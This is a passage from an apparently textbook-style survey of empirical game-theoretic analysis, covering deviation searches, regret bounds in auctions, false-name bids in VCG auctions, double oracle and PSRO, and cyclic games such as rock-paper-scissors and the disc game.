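Phelps and colleagues see the result as a success for the method, since it found a weakness in a sophisticated strategy. They are right about full-game regret, because a gain that depends on the simulator's values is still a gain in the base game. Whether a real trader could earn it depends on how well the simulator matches the market.

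### Reinforcement learning in continuous trading

In a continuous double auction, traders can make offers at any time, and a trade takes place as soon as a buyer's offer meets a seller's. A good strategy may need to react to recent trades and the time left. Reinforcement learning suits this game because it can learn from events within a run, rather than only from the run's overall score.

Julian Schvartzman and Michael Wellman used Q-learning in 2009 to look for profitable deviations. Q-learning estimates the total future reward from each action in each kind of situation and updates the estimate as rewards arrive. They held the other traders' strategies fixed so that the learner did not have to adapt to opponents who were also changing.

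The learned policies were profitable deviations from three earlier hand-written strategies. *Zero intelligence* makes random offers within limits set by the trader's own value. *Zero intelligence plus* adjusts its profit margin as the market moves. *GDX* extends Gjerstad-Dickhaut by planning over the time that remains. Researchers had been developing strategies like these since the 1990s, so beating them is stronger evidence of a gap in the list than beating a few newly written rules would be. Schvartzman and Wellman also added learned strategies to the empirical game and trained again, an early form of expanding the list in rounds.

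### Learning a response to every profile

The searches described so far start from scratch whenever the analyst changes the profile. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, propose methods that reuse what was learned about one profile when searching the next. In their example, one player chooses $x$ and earns $xy$, while the other chooses $y$ and loses $xy$. The second player wants a negative $y$ when $x$ is positive and a positive $y$ when $x$ is negative. If both players keep improving in small steps, they circle the equilibrium at zero, and the second player has to relearn a good response every time $x$ changes sign.

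In Martin and Sandholm's first method, a neural network takes the whole profile as input and returns a response for each player. The network can learn to return a negative $y$ when $x$ is positive and a positive $y$ when $x$ is negative, so it doesn't have to relearn its response each time $x$ changes sign. They train the network to increase the players' gains from deviating while training the profile to reduce those gains.

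Their second method keeps several candidate responses for each player and uses whichever earns most against the current profile. In some games, the same response was always best, so the others never changed and didn't help. Martin and Sandholm therefore update all of them at every step, giving more weight to those that earn more. They report that both methods outperformed earlier ones on a range of games with continuous choices.

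Training adjusts the profile to do well against the same responses used to measure its regret, so the analyst still needs to run a new search for profitable deviations from the final profile.

### Picking the best of many noisy estimates

When a search keeps the strategy with the highest estimated gain, noise tends to have inflated that estimate. In the earlier example of 50 test strategies with no true gain, a standard error of 0.01 would make the best one appear to gain about 0.022 on average. This is more than the true full-game regret of 0.019 when both bidders in the two-bidder auction use the fraction 0.7.

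The error grows slowly with the number of candidates, averaging 0.032 for 1,000 and 0.039 for 10,000. An optimiser can also build on lucky results. A genetic search, for example, may spend several generations recombining strings that scored well only by chance.

Fresh runs remove this error for the chosen candidate, but re-testing only the top candidate can miss a real deviation. If one of the 50 candidates has a true gain of 0.01 and the others have none, it ranks first only about 13 per cent of the time. The analyst would usually re-test a candidate with no true gain and report no gain. The real deviation ranks in the top ten a little over half of the time, so it is worth re-testing several candidates.

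Li and Wellman measured regret against a pool of several hundred trained strategies. They estimated every gain from 5,000 runs, re-tested the best ten with 50,000 runs each, and reported the largest of the new estimates. In the example with 50 worthless candidates, re-testing the best ten with ten times as many runs would cut the standard error to 0.0032, and the largest new estimate would average about 0.005 instead of 0.022. A third set of runs for the final winner alone would remove the remaining upward bias.

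Jecmen, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Bounding Regret in Empirical Games*, calculate a confidence interval for the largest gain over a listed set of strategies, which avoids a separate re-test. Their method estimates the gain from each strategy with a margin of error. It then picks the strategy with the highest plausible gain, simulates the payoff that would most narrow that strategy's margin, and repeats until the interval is as narrow as the analyst wants.

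The method estimates an interval for the largest gain among the listed strategies only, and it can do this without identifying the best one. If two strategies gain 0.050 and 0.051, telling which is better would take many runs, but an interval from 0.04 to 0.06 contains both gains. For $K$ strategies and an interval of width $W$, the number of runs grows at most in proportion to $K/W^2$, apart from a term for the confidence level.

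### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no gain shows only that this optimiser, with this budget, found no profitable deviation in this family. A better strategy may exist outside the family, or inside it if the optimiser failed to reach it or sampling error obscured its gain.

A strategy that did well in earlier tests can gain nothing by deviating from a profile even when other strategies would gain a lot. Li and Wellman tested several trained profiles for an auction in which five bidders compete for five identical goods, each sold in a separate second-price auction at the same time. One of their test strategies was a hand-written rule that chooses bids from predicted prices. An earlier study had found it effective against a broad range of other rules. It gained nothing against the final profiles of two of their training methods, while the best strategies in the trained pool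 gained an average of 28.9 and 26.0 against them. An analyst with only the hand-written rule would have reported zero regret for both profiles.

The number of search iterations can matter as much as the choice of method. Vorobeychik and Wellman compared a direct search for a good bidding rule with a method that finds good bids for a sample of private values and fits a line through them. In a two-bidder first-price auction, cutting the search from 150 iterations to 20 harmed the direct search much more than the line-fitting method. Failing to find a profitable deviation in 20 iterations would therefore have been weaker evidence that none existed if the search was direct.

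An analyst can judge how much a search's failure to find a profitable deviation means by planting one and checking whether the search finds it. One way is to remove a strong strategy from the list and solve the game without it. In the two-bidder auction with the list 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, removing 0.5 leaves an equilibrium at 0.7. Switching to 0.5 is already known to gain 0.019, so the search should find a gain of at least that much. This also works in games too complex to compute an exact best response, since the analyst only needs to simulate the removed strategy to measure its gain. Another way is to weaken the opponents, for example by capping their bids at 0.4, and see whether the search learns to bid just above the cap.

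The test should use the same family, optimiser and budget as the real search, and nobody should tune them after seeing where the planted deviation is. Repeating the test from different random starting points gives a detection rate. If the search finds the planted deviation in all 20 trials, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate is at least 86 per cent. Planting deviations with smaller and smaller gains shows the smallest gain that the search reliably detects.

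When a search finds no profitable deviation, the probability that the profile is stable depends on both the search's detection rate and how likely such a deviation was beforehand. Suppose the analyst initially put the chance of one at 50 per cent. If the search detects 90 per cent of profitable deviations and never reports a false one, finding nothing lowers that chance to 9 per cent. If it detects only half of them, the chance is still 33 per cent.

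These figures assume that real deviations are as easy to find as the planted ones. A search that always recovers a missing bid fraction may still fail to find a strategy that loses money in early rounds to mislead the other bidders, so planting several kinds of deviations helps.

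## Proving that no profitable deviation exists

A search for deviations gives only a lower bound on full-game regret. An upper bound is a number $B$ that no deviation in the base game can beat:

$$\epsilon_i^{\Gamma}(\sigma) \le B$$

If $B$ is small, the profile is an approximate equilibrium of the base game, regardless of which strategies the analyst tested. To prove such a bound, the analyst has to limit the payoffs of strategies that nobody has simulated. This requires a known property of the game that restricts how much payoffs can change between the tested points.

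In the two-bidder first-price auction, the payoff formula has a single peak, so one line of algebra covered every possible bid. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (2026) shows the difficulty when an algorithm can only query the game at chosen points. The proof compares a uniform distribution of bidders' values with one that differs only in a gap between two queried points, where probability builds up more slowly and then faster. An algorithm gets the same answers from both distributions, so it returns the same bidding rule. If the gap is wide, that rule cannot be a good enough equilibrium for both. The number of queries must therefore grow as the required accuracy increases, however fast the computer is.

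### Extending a bound between tested values

In *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) derive an upper bound for auctions in which bidders can bid on bundles of goods. They wanted to avoid what they call the false precision problem, where an equilibrium looks accurate only because the algorithm searched a simplified game.

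Their program therefore first searches for an equilibrium using simplified strategies, then verifies the result against every bid the model allows. Verification bounds a bidder's gain from deviating at each value the bidder might have. This is stricter than the regret figures given so far for auctions, which average the gain over those values.

A bidder has infinitely many possible values, and the program can test only some of them. It covers the rest as follows, here for a bidder who wants one bundle:

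1. A fixed bid wins with some probability $q$ and costs $c$ on average, so a bidder with value $v$ earns $qv - c$. If the bidder's value carries no information about the other bids, $q$ and $c$ do not depend on $v$, and the payoff is a straight line in $v$.
2. The best-response payoff $U^*(v)$ is the highest of these lines, with one line for each bid. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, so between two tested values it never rises above the straight line joining its heights at those values.
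3. Before verification, the program converts each strategy into steps, so that a bidder makes the same bid $s$ for all values between neighbouring grid points $a$ and $b$. The payoff from staying with the strategy is then also a straight line on that interval.
4. The gap between two straight lines is largest at one end. For every value from $a$ up to $b$, the gain from deviating is therefore at most

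$$\max\left\{U^*(a) - u(a, s),\ U^*(b) - u(b, s)\right\}$$

Suppose that in the two-bidder auction the opponent bids half of their value, and the bidder bids 0.3 for all values from 0.6 to 0.7. This bid wins 60 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.18 at a value of 0.6 and 0.24 at 0.7. A best response earns $v^2/2$, which is 0.18 and 0.245 at those values. Because $v^2/2$ is convex, it never rises above the straight line between these two payoffs, so the bidder can gain at most 0.005 by deviating at any value in the interval. At 0.65, for example, the line gives 0.2125, slightly more than the true best-response payoff of 0.21125.

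Converting strategies into steps can itself create regret. If both bidders use ten such steps, each bid has a probability of one in ten, and a bidder can beat an opponent on the same step by bidding slightly more. With ties broken at random, a bidder with a value near 1 gains about 0.0275 this way. With 1,000 steps, the gain falls to about 0.00025. The program returns the step strategies with the bound to show which profile the bound applies to.

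For a bidder interested in several bundles, the interval becomes a box of values, and the program checks its corners. The proof makes no assumption about how the auction chooses winners or sets prices, but it requires that each bidder's payoff be value minus payment, which rules out risk aversion, and that bidders' values be bounded and independent. Independence rules out, for example, an oil lease where one bidder's high estimate suggests that the others' estimates are high too. When these conditions fail, the program only reports the largest gain it finds on a dense grid of values, which is again a lower bound.

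### Cost and accuracy

Bosshard and colleagues first tested the program on auctions with two goods and three bidders, two of whom wanted one good each while the third wanted both. They ran it 50 times on each of 16 versions. The reported regret was below 0.00001 in every run, and the median time was 107 seconds on one processor. In half of the versions the values were correlated, so the reported regret was an estimate rather than a bound. In the other half, the upper and lower bounds agreed to within the computer's rounding error once the program used 8,192 grid points.

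They then moved to eight goods and six bidders, each wanting either of two bundles. Four bidders valued each bundle between 0 and 1, and the other two valued each between 0 and 2. They tried first-price payments and VCG-nearest, a common rule that sets payments as close as possible to those of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction described below, while ensuring that no group of bidders would have offered the seller more.

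| Payment rule | Upper bound on regret | Search (core-hours) | Verification (core-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.0097 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| First-price | 0.0019 | 82.6 | 115.2 |
| VCG-nearest | 0.0091 | 38.0 | 120.3 |
| VCG-nearest | 0.0019 | 959.7 | 2,961.0 |

Verification took longer than search in every run, and cutting the bound to about a fifth took roughly 25 to 60 times as much computation.

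The VCG-nearest equilibrium contains a strategy that a list of bid fractions below 1 would have left out. A bidder with a very high value for one bundle sometimes bids more for the other bundle than it is worth to them. This raises the other winners' payments and lowers the bidder's own, with little risk of winning that other bundle.

The reported bound may not be a true bound, however, because the theorem uses the exact best-response payoff at each grid point, while the program estimates expected payoffs by sampling and looks for the best bid with a local search. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, object that the theoretical analysis leaves out both the sampling error and the search error. The search error is more worrying, because missing the best bid makes both $U^*$ and the reported bound too low. In the earlier auction where the opponent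 never bid above 0.4, a search that stayed at the lower peak would report no gain for a bidder who has a value of 0.6 and bids 0.3, when the true gain is about 0.07.

Bosshard and colleagues acknowledge that their figures depend on the search settings, and they verified them with more samples and a longer search. Repeating the verification with new random numbers barely changed the results, but a search can miss the same peak every time. Comparison with known solutions is better evidence. In all 16 small auctions, the computed bids were within 0.004 of the equilibrium derived by hand. One apparent exception came from a mistake in the published formula, which its authors then corrected.

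### Bounds that include sampling error

Pieroth and Sandholm prove an upper bound on the gain from deviating that accounts for every approximation. They take $N$ samples of the other players' bids, calculate the average payoff from each bid on a grid, and find the largest gain over the current strategy. They then add an allowance for any gain that the samples and the grid could have missed.

For $n$ bidders with payoffs between −1 and 1, the allowance for sampling error is

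$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d}{N}\log\frac{eN}{d}} + 2\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2n}{\delta}}$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, and the final bound holds with probability at least $1-3\delta$. The *pseudo-dimension* $d$ measures how varied the payoff functions are. The more varied they are, the more likely it is that chance makes some bid look better or worse than it is.

This allowance is large. With two bidders, 95 per cent confidence and $d = 1$, the smallest value that matters, it is about 0.028 for a million samples and 0.001 for a billion. For comparison, when both bidders in the two-bidder auction use the fraction 0.7, a bidder can gain at most 0.057 at any value. The actual sampling error will usually be much smaller than the allowance, but the theorem must also hold in unfavourable cases.

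The grid needs its own allowance because a bidder's payoff jumps when their bid passes the highest opposing bid. Pieroth and Sandholm require these jumps to be spread out, a property called *dispersion*. If at most $k$ of the $N$ samples have a jump within a distance $w$ of any given bid, moving to the nearest grid point changes the average payoff by at most

$$\frac{N-k}{N}Lw + \frac{2k}{N}$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the payoff changes between jumps, which is 1 in a first-price auction. Suppose the opponent's bids are uniform between 0 and 0.5 and $w$ is 0.001. Only about 0.4 per cent of the samples have a jump that close to a given bid, so the allowance is about 0.009. If the opponent bids 0.7 of their value but never more than 0.4, then 43 per cent of the samples jump at exactly 0.4. The allowance rises to about 0.86, and the bound is useless. The complete bound adds this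 allowance several times, because it moves both values and bids to the grid.

Pieroth and Sandholm guarantee dispersion by assuming that values are not too concentrated and that each bidder's bids change neither too quickly nor too slowly as the value changes. This excludes bidders who make the same bid over a range of values, as they might with a budget or a minimum price. It also excludes the step strategies that Bosshard and colleagues need for their proof, so the two methods cannot verify exactly the same profile.

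Unlike the convexity proof, the sampling method can handle correlated values. It divides each bidder's possible information into groups and adds an allowance for how much the other players' likely behaviour varies within a group. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik had earlier claimed a guarantee of this kind for truthful bidding, but withdrew it after Pieroth and Sandholm pointed out that the proof omitted deviations in which the bid depends on the bidder's value.

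With correlated values, the guarantee covers only the average gain, so a large mistake in a rare situation can go undetected. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) gives the same warning about its numerical test of 150 learned profiles, all of which passed a threshold of $10^{-3}n/2$, where $n$ is the number of bidders. With two bidders the threshold is 0.001, so a profile could still pass if it included a decision that loses 0.5 but arises only once in a thousand auctions.

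The sampling bounds become impractical for auctions of many goods with bids on every bundle. With $l$ goods, the bound on the pseudo-dimension grows in proportion to $l2^l$. The grid spacing in the theorem also shrinks with a power of $2^{l+1}$, which is 512 for eight goods. Pieroth and Sandholm suggest looking for better bounds in auctions with more structure, such as those where the goods are substitutes.

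### Actions outside the model

A proof over the full strategy space covers only the actions that the model includes. Bosshard and colleagues let bidders bid any amount, but only on bundles chosen in advance, which in their experiments are the bundles a bidder wants. A bidder might gain by bidding on an unwanted bundle, and the bound would not include that gain.

A short argument is sometimes enough to extend a proof to an additional action. In *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026), sellers of data submit reports to a buyer, and one theorem shows that a seller can gain at most a small amount by submitting a report other than the prescribed one. The theorem does not cover opting out, but opting out earns zero and the prescribed report earns at least zero on average, so the bound still holds when sellers have that choice.

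The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction is a case where an added action breaks the guarantee. This auction gives the goods to the bidders who report the highest total value. Each winner pays the amount by which their participation lowers the total reported value that the other bidders receive. If $W_{-i}$ is the highest total that the others could have received without bidder $i$, then bidder $i$'s payoff is

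$$\text{own value} + \text{others' reported value} - W_{-i}$$

The bidder cannot change $W_{-i}$. The auction maximises the sum of the first two terms when the bidder reports truthfully, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. An auction with this property is called *strategy-proof*. The proof covers every report the bidder could make, so the truthful profile has zero regret.

In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) show that this proof assumes each bidder has one identity. Suppose a bidder values each of two goods at 6 and both at 12, while a rival values only the pair, at 8. If the bidder bids truthfully under one name, she wins both goods and pays 8, the value that the rival loses, for a profit of 4.

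Now the bidder opens a second account and bids 6 for one good under each name. Without the first name's bid, the best allocation would give the rival both goods, worth 8. With it, the other participants receive a value of 6, because the second name wins a good. The bidder therefore pays $8 - 6 = 2$ under the first name, and likewise 2 under the second. The bidder gets the same goods for 4 instead of 8, so profit rises from 4 to 8.

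The proof fails because one of the "others" is now the bidder's own second account, so the bidder can change $W_{-i}$ and the others' reported value.

The bidder does better than by splitting truthfully if each name bids 8 for its good. Each name then pays $8 - 8 = 0$, and the bidder receives both goods for nothing. Truthful bidding under one name therefore has a regret of at least 8, although its regret is zero in the model with one identity. The higher bids are risky if the rival's value is unknown, because against a rival who values the pair at 15, the bidder would win but pay 14 for goods worth 12.

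### No efficient auction avoids the problem

A different payment rule cannot solve this without giving up something else. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for bundles can always give the goods to those who value them most and also make truthful bidding under one name a dominant strategy when bidders can invent identities. The proof works by contradiction, and the numbers from the example are enough to follow it:

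1. Suppose two separate bidders each value one good at 6, and the rival values the pair at 8. An efficient auction gives the two bidders one good each. Either would still win with a value just above 2, and the auction cannot charge a bidder more than their value. Each can therefore pay at most about 2, or a bidder with a value of 6 would report the lower value.
2. One bidder who values each good at 6 could use two names to imitate those bidders, and pay at most about 4 for both goods. To make this pointless, the auction must charge no more than that under one name.
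3. Now suppose the bidder values each good at only 3. Efficiency requires the rival to win, since 8 is more than 6. But the bidder could report 6 for each good, win both and pay at most about 4, for a profit of about 2. Truthful bidding is therefore not dominant.

One sufficient condition for the VCG auction to be safe from false names is *gross substitutes*. It means that raising the price of some goods never makes a bidder stop wanting another good whose price has not changed. The rival in the example violates this condition because a higher price for one good can make the other worthless to them. Identical units satisfy it if each further unit is worth no more than the last. The proof also requires the reported values to satisfy the condition, so an irrational report from one bidder could make false names profitable for another.

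Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000) gave up efficiency instead in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*. Their LDS protocol keeps truthful bidding optimal when bidders can use false names, but does not always give the goods to the bidders who value them most. In simulations, it still produced more total value than always selling everything as a single bundle.

Even a proof that covers bids under false names considers only one bidder deviating at a time. In another example from Yokoo and colleagues, two bidders each value one good at 10 and another at 9, but they prefer different goods, and both value the pair at 18. These values satisfy gross substitutes, so false names do not help. If both bid truthfully, each wins their preferred good, pays 8 and profits by 2. If both pretend to want only their preferred good, each still wins it but pays nothing and profits by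 10.

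## Adding strategies round by round, and why it may not end

An analyst who finds a profitable deviation can add it to the list of strategies, solve the larger game and search again. Wellman and colleagues describe an automated version of this loop as one of the most popular ways to build an empirical game. The loop reaches an equilibrium of the base game within a few rounds in some games, but in others it takes an impractical number of rounds or never ends. The early rounds can look the same in either case.

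### Double oracle

The basic form of the loop is *double oracle*, which *Policy Space Response Oracles* traces to a 2003 paper by McMahan and colleagues. An *oracle* here is any procedure that returns a best response. With two players, the method works as follows:

1. Start with a short list for each player, perhaps a single strategy.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game.
3. For each player, find a best response in the base game to the other player's equilibrium strategy.
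4. If neither response earns more than the equilibrium does, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the lists and return to step 2.

No listed strategy gains against a restricted equilibrium, so any response that earns more must be missing from the list. Each round therefore adds at least one new strategy unless the method stops, and in a finite game it must eventually stop. When it does, no strategy in the base game gains, so the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the base game.

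In a two-player zero-sum game, the best responses also show how far the method still has to go. Such a game has a *value* $v$, the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the restricted equilibrium strategies, then

$$\min_{t} u_1(\sigma_1, t) \le v \le \max_{s} u_1(s, \sigma_2)$$

The left side is what player 1 earns from $\sigma_1$ against player 2's best response, which is the amount $\sigma_1$ guarantees. The right side is the most that player 1 can earn against $\sigma_2$. The gap between them is the sum of the two players' regrets. Because each side depends on only one player's strategy, the analyst can keep the best $\sigma_1$ and the best $\sigma_2$ found so far, even if they come from different rounds. The gap for this pair never widens, even if the latest equilibrium has a higher regret than the one before.

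Rock-paper-scissors shows the method at work. A win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and a tie pays 0. Both players start with Rock.

| List | Restricted equilibrium | Best response | Regret of the equilibrium | Lowest regret of any listed profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 | 1 |
| Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | Each with probability 1/3 | None gains | 0 | 0 |

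Adding Paper does not lower the equilibrium's regret. It does improve the list, because both players could now use Rock a third of the time and Paper the rest, and against that mixture Paper and Scissors each gain only 1/3. The restricted equilibrium doesn't use this mixture, so an analyst who watched only the equilibrium's regret would see no progress until the last addition. The same is true of the four-strategy game, where regret went from 3 to 4 to 5 before reaching 0.

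### How long it can take

A game with a longer cycle can take far more rounds. Suppose strategies are numbered 1 to 1,000 and each beats every lower-numbered one, except that strategy 1 beats strategy 1,000. Starting from strategy 1, strategies 2 to 999 are all best responses. If the oracle always returns the lowest-numbered best response, it adds 2, then 3, and so on. The regret is 1 for the first 999 lists and falls to 0 only when strategy 1,000 is added. If the oracle returns the highest-numbered best response instead, it adds 999 and then 1,000, and the method stops with three strategies.

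*Policy Space Response Oracles* cites a 2024 proof by Zhang and Sandholm that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds in games with several moves. The proof relies on an assumption about how the oracle breaks ties. In a large game, a guarantee that the method ends may therefore have little practical value.

The method can also end quickly at an equilibrium that the players would like to avoid. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so finding one is usually enough. That is not true of other games. Wang and Wellman (2024), in *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use the traveller's dilemma as an example. Two players each name a number from 1 to 5. If they name the same number, each earns that number plus 1. Otherwise, the player with the lower number earns that number plus 3, and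 the other player earns the lower number minus 1.

If both players start with only 5 on their lists, each earns 6, but a player who switches to 4 earns 7. Once 4 is on the list, both use it and earn 5, and 3 becomes the best response. The method stops after adding 1, when both players use 1, each earns 2, and the regret is 0. The starting profile has a regret of only 1 and gives each player three times as much. Wang and Wellman therefore tried training new strategies to value the other player's payoff as well as their own. In their bargaining games, this led to equilibria with higher total payoffs. One version worked best with a weight of 0.8 on a player's own payoff and 0.2 on the other player's.

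### Learned strategies and overfitting

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, adapt this loop to games too large for exact calculation. Unlike double oracle, PSRO gets payoffs from simulation and new strategies from a learning algorithm, usually reinforcement learning, although a genetic search or a language model could also supply them. PSRO also lets the analyst train new strategies against a target other than the restricted equilibrium.

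The target stays fixed while the new policy trains against it. The analyst then adds the policy to the list and simulates the strategy profiles missing from the payoff table. If two players each have $k$ strategies and each gain one, the table needs $2k+1$ new profiles.

A new policy trained against the restricted equilibrium can fit that target too closely. With Rock and Paper on the list, the target is Paper alone, so a learner never plays against Rock during training. Suppose it could learn either of two policies that always beat Paper, one of which ties with Rock while the other loses to it. Both earn 1 in training, so training gives the learner no reason to prefer the one that ties with Rock. If the target included Rock 10 per cent of the time, the two policies would earn 0.9 and 0.8. *Policy Space Response Oracles* describes this as overfitting to the equilibrium of the restricted game.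 It also describes a second kind of overfitting that occurs in games with several equilibria, where every round improves on the same equilibrium and large parts of the strategy space stay unexplored.

Lanctot and colleagues responded with projected replicator dynamics, which keeps every listed strategy in the target at or above a minimum probability. Later methods mix the equilibrium with a uniform distribution over the list or with targets from earlier rounds. Too much mixing, however, can keep a round from adding a new strategy. If Rock's share of the target is above one third, the best response is Paper, which is already on the list.

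### When the responses are only approximate

A learning algorithm may miss a profitable deviation, so the procedure may stop before it reaches an equilibrium of the full game. In rock-paper-scissors, an oracle that never tries Scissors would stop at Paper, where the true regret is 1. The bounds on the value of a zero-sum game can fail for the same reason. If player 1's training misses the best response to $\sigma_2$, the estimated upper bound may be lower than the game's true value.

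*Policy Space Response Oracles* uses the term *resource-bounded Nash equilibrium*, from Oliehoek and colleagues, for a profile against which no better response has been found with the available resources. Approximate responses can still lead to an equilibrium in a finite game if every attempt has some chance of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists, but only if the search continues after failed attempts. If each training run has a 5 per cent chance of success and the runs are independent, there is a 36 per cent chance that twenty runs will all miss the deviation. Reducing that chance to below 5 per cent takes 59 runs.

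### Three reasons for not settling

In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle must end because there are only three strategies. It never ends in a game where two players each name a whole number, with no upper limit, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. If the list runs from 1 to $k$, both players choose $k$ in the restricted equilibrium, but $k+1$ beats it. Once $k+1$ is added, $k+2$ beats that, and so on.

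This game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Against any fixed mixture, a player can earn nearly 1 by naming a number so large that the opponent almost never reaches it. In an equilibrium both players would have to earn nearly 1, but their payoffs add up to zero. For the same reason, every profile has a summed regret of 2, however many numbers are on the list. Adding even a million numbers therefore doesn't make a more stable mixture available, although adding Paper did in rock-paper-scissors.

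Endless improvement is harmless when the improvements shrink quickly enough. Suppose that naming $x$ gives a player a strength of $1 - 1/x$, and each player's payoff is their own strength minus the other's. A larger number is always better, so there is still no equilibrium. But when both players name 100, neither can gain as much as 0.01 by switching, so an analyst who can tolerate a regret of 0.01 can stop adding strategies there.

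The base game can also change. Suppose that after double oracle has solved rock-paper-scissors, the rules add a fourth move, Well, which beats Rock and Scissors but loses to Paper. Against the old equilibrium, Well wins two times in three and loses the rest, so it earns 1/3 on average. The new equilibrium mixes Paper, Scissors and Well equally, and Rock drops out. Double oracle solved the original game correctly, but its guarantee doesn't extend to the new one. The second account in the auction with false names is the same kind of change.

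With a long cycle, the loop therefore ends if the analyst can run enough rounds. With endless improvement, it ends only if the analyst accepts some regret, and sometimes not even then. Added actions require a new analysis. A long cycle is hard to tell from endless improvement while the loop is running. In the game with 1,000 strategies, each of the first 998 additions may beat everything before it, just as in the game without an upper limit. The cycle becomes visible only when strategy 1,000 is added and loses to an old strategy.

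### Splitting a game into two parts

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a way to measure how much of a game is an order of strength and how much is cycling. Let $\phi(v, w)$ be the payoff to strategy $v$ against strategy $w$ in a symmetric zero-sum game. They prove that every such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part:

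$$\phi(v, w) = \left[f(v) - f(w)\right] + c(v, w)$$

The rating $f(v)$ is the average payoff of $v$ against all strategies. The remainder $c(v, w)$ averages zero over all opponents $w$ for every $v$, so a strategy's gains against some opponents in this part are offset by its losses to others.

With only Rock and Paper, weighted equally, Paper has a rating of 1/2 and Rock has −1/2. The difference of 1 equals Paper's payoff against Rock, so the game is entirely transitive. Adding Scissors makes all three ratings zero and the game entirely cyclic. Paper still beats Rock by 1, but that payoff now belongs to the cyclic part of the game instead of the transitive part. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, a strategy that appears inferior may always turn out to belong to a cycle the analyst has only partly observed.

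The split also depends on how much weight each strategy gets. If the sample contains two copies of Scissors, Rock's rating rises to 1/4 and Paper's falls to −1/4, even though the second copy adds no new strategy.

A large cyclic part does not prove that there are cycles either. Suppose A beats both B and C by 0.1, and B beats C by 1. The order of strength is clearly A, B, C. But B has the highest rating, 0.3 against A's 0.07, because of its large win over C, and the cyclic part has to make up the difference between the results and what the ratings predict. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo, which predicts results in chess and other games from the difference between two players' ratings, can rank players wrongly in this way.

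### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues' main example of a purely cyclic game is the *disc game*. Each player chooses a point in a disc, and the payoff for choosing $v = (v_1, v_2)$ against $w = (w_1, w_2)$ is

$$\phi(v, w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1$$

This equals the product of the two points' distances from the centre and the sine of the angle from $v$ to $w$. A point therefore beats any point less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. In a disc of radius 1, three evenly spaced points on the edge form a rock-paper-scissors cycle in which each win has a payoff of 0.87. Halving their distances from the centre cuts the payoff to 0.22. The centre ties with every point, so it is an equilibrium for both players to choose it.

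In *self-play*, a learner trains only against its own latest version. The best response to a point on the disc's edge is the edge point a quarter turn clockwise, which earns 1. After four rounds of best responses, the learner is back at its starting point and no stronger than before, even though each version beat the previous one.

Double oracle avoids this by keeping the old points. Starting from one point on the edge, it stops with at most four points, because an evenly balanced mixture of points around the centre ties with every point, just as the centre does. So double oracle can reach an equilibrium with only a few strategies even when the game is purely cyclic and has infinitely many.

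Balduzzi and colleagues want to discover all the useful ways of playing, so they regard such an early stop as a failure. A list of three points near the centre contains an equilibrium, but points on the edge win more against a weak opponent. Their alternative trains each strategy used in the restricted equilibrium only against the strategies it beats or ties, so the list can keep growing after regret has reached zero. They warn that in a game with many narrow tricks, this method may produce a large collection of specialists, each good against one opponent.

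The disc game also shows how sampling can hide a cycle. Bertrand and colleagues study a version in which the formula determines the probability of winning. They prove that, apart from borderline cases, any sample of players is either perfectly transitive or forms a single cycle through all of them. The players form a cycle if their points surround the centre. If an analyst samples players from only one half of the disc, the game looks perfectly transitive.

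### The spinning-top study

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that games people play for enjoyment resemble a spinning top, with strength as the vertical axis and the amount of cycling as the width. There are few ways to play extremely well or extremely badly, and many ways to play at a middling level that beat one another in cycles.

As part of their case, they prove that very long cycles exist. Suppose two players can each make a series of harmless moves before either is bound to win or lose. They can use those moves to signal identification numbers, then look up in an agreed table which of them should win, and the other resigns. Since the table can contain any pattern of wins, it can contain a cycle through all the numbers. In Go, each player can fill one half of the board in an order that encodes a number, which gives a cycle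 of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In noughts and crosses, the same argument can produce any pattern of wins among 47 strategies.

Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people don't play like this, and an oracle that returned strong strategies would not need to go through such a cycle step by step. The proof shows that long cycles exist, but not that an analyst will encounter them.

They therefore also sampled strategies from nine games. Eight were small board games: noughts and crosses, a version in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Go and Quoridor, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game, they generated 2,000 programs that chose moves by looking between zero and nine moves ahead or by running 10, 100 or 1,000 random simulations. Some of the programs tried to lose. Every pair played twice, with each program moving first once. After duplicates were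 removed, an average of about 1,000 programs per game remained. The ninth game was StarCraft II, for which they used the results of 900 players from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar.

Czarnecki and colleagues measured cycling by counting the three-way cycles that pass through each strategy and by sorting the strategies into *Nash clusters*. To form the clusters, they solved the sampled game, put every strategy that its equilibrium uses into the top cluster, removed those strategies, and repeated this with the rest until none were left. Each cluster contains one strategy in a perfectly ordered game, while rock-paper-scissors has a single cluster containing all three strategies.

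In all nine games, the clusters were largest at medium strength and shrank towards the strongest and weakest play. In Go on the 3×3 board, though, even the strongest clusters contained several strategies.

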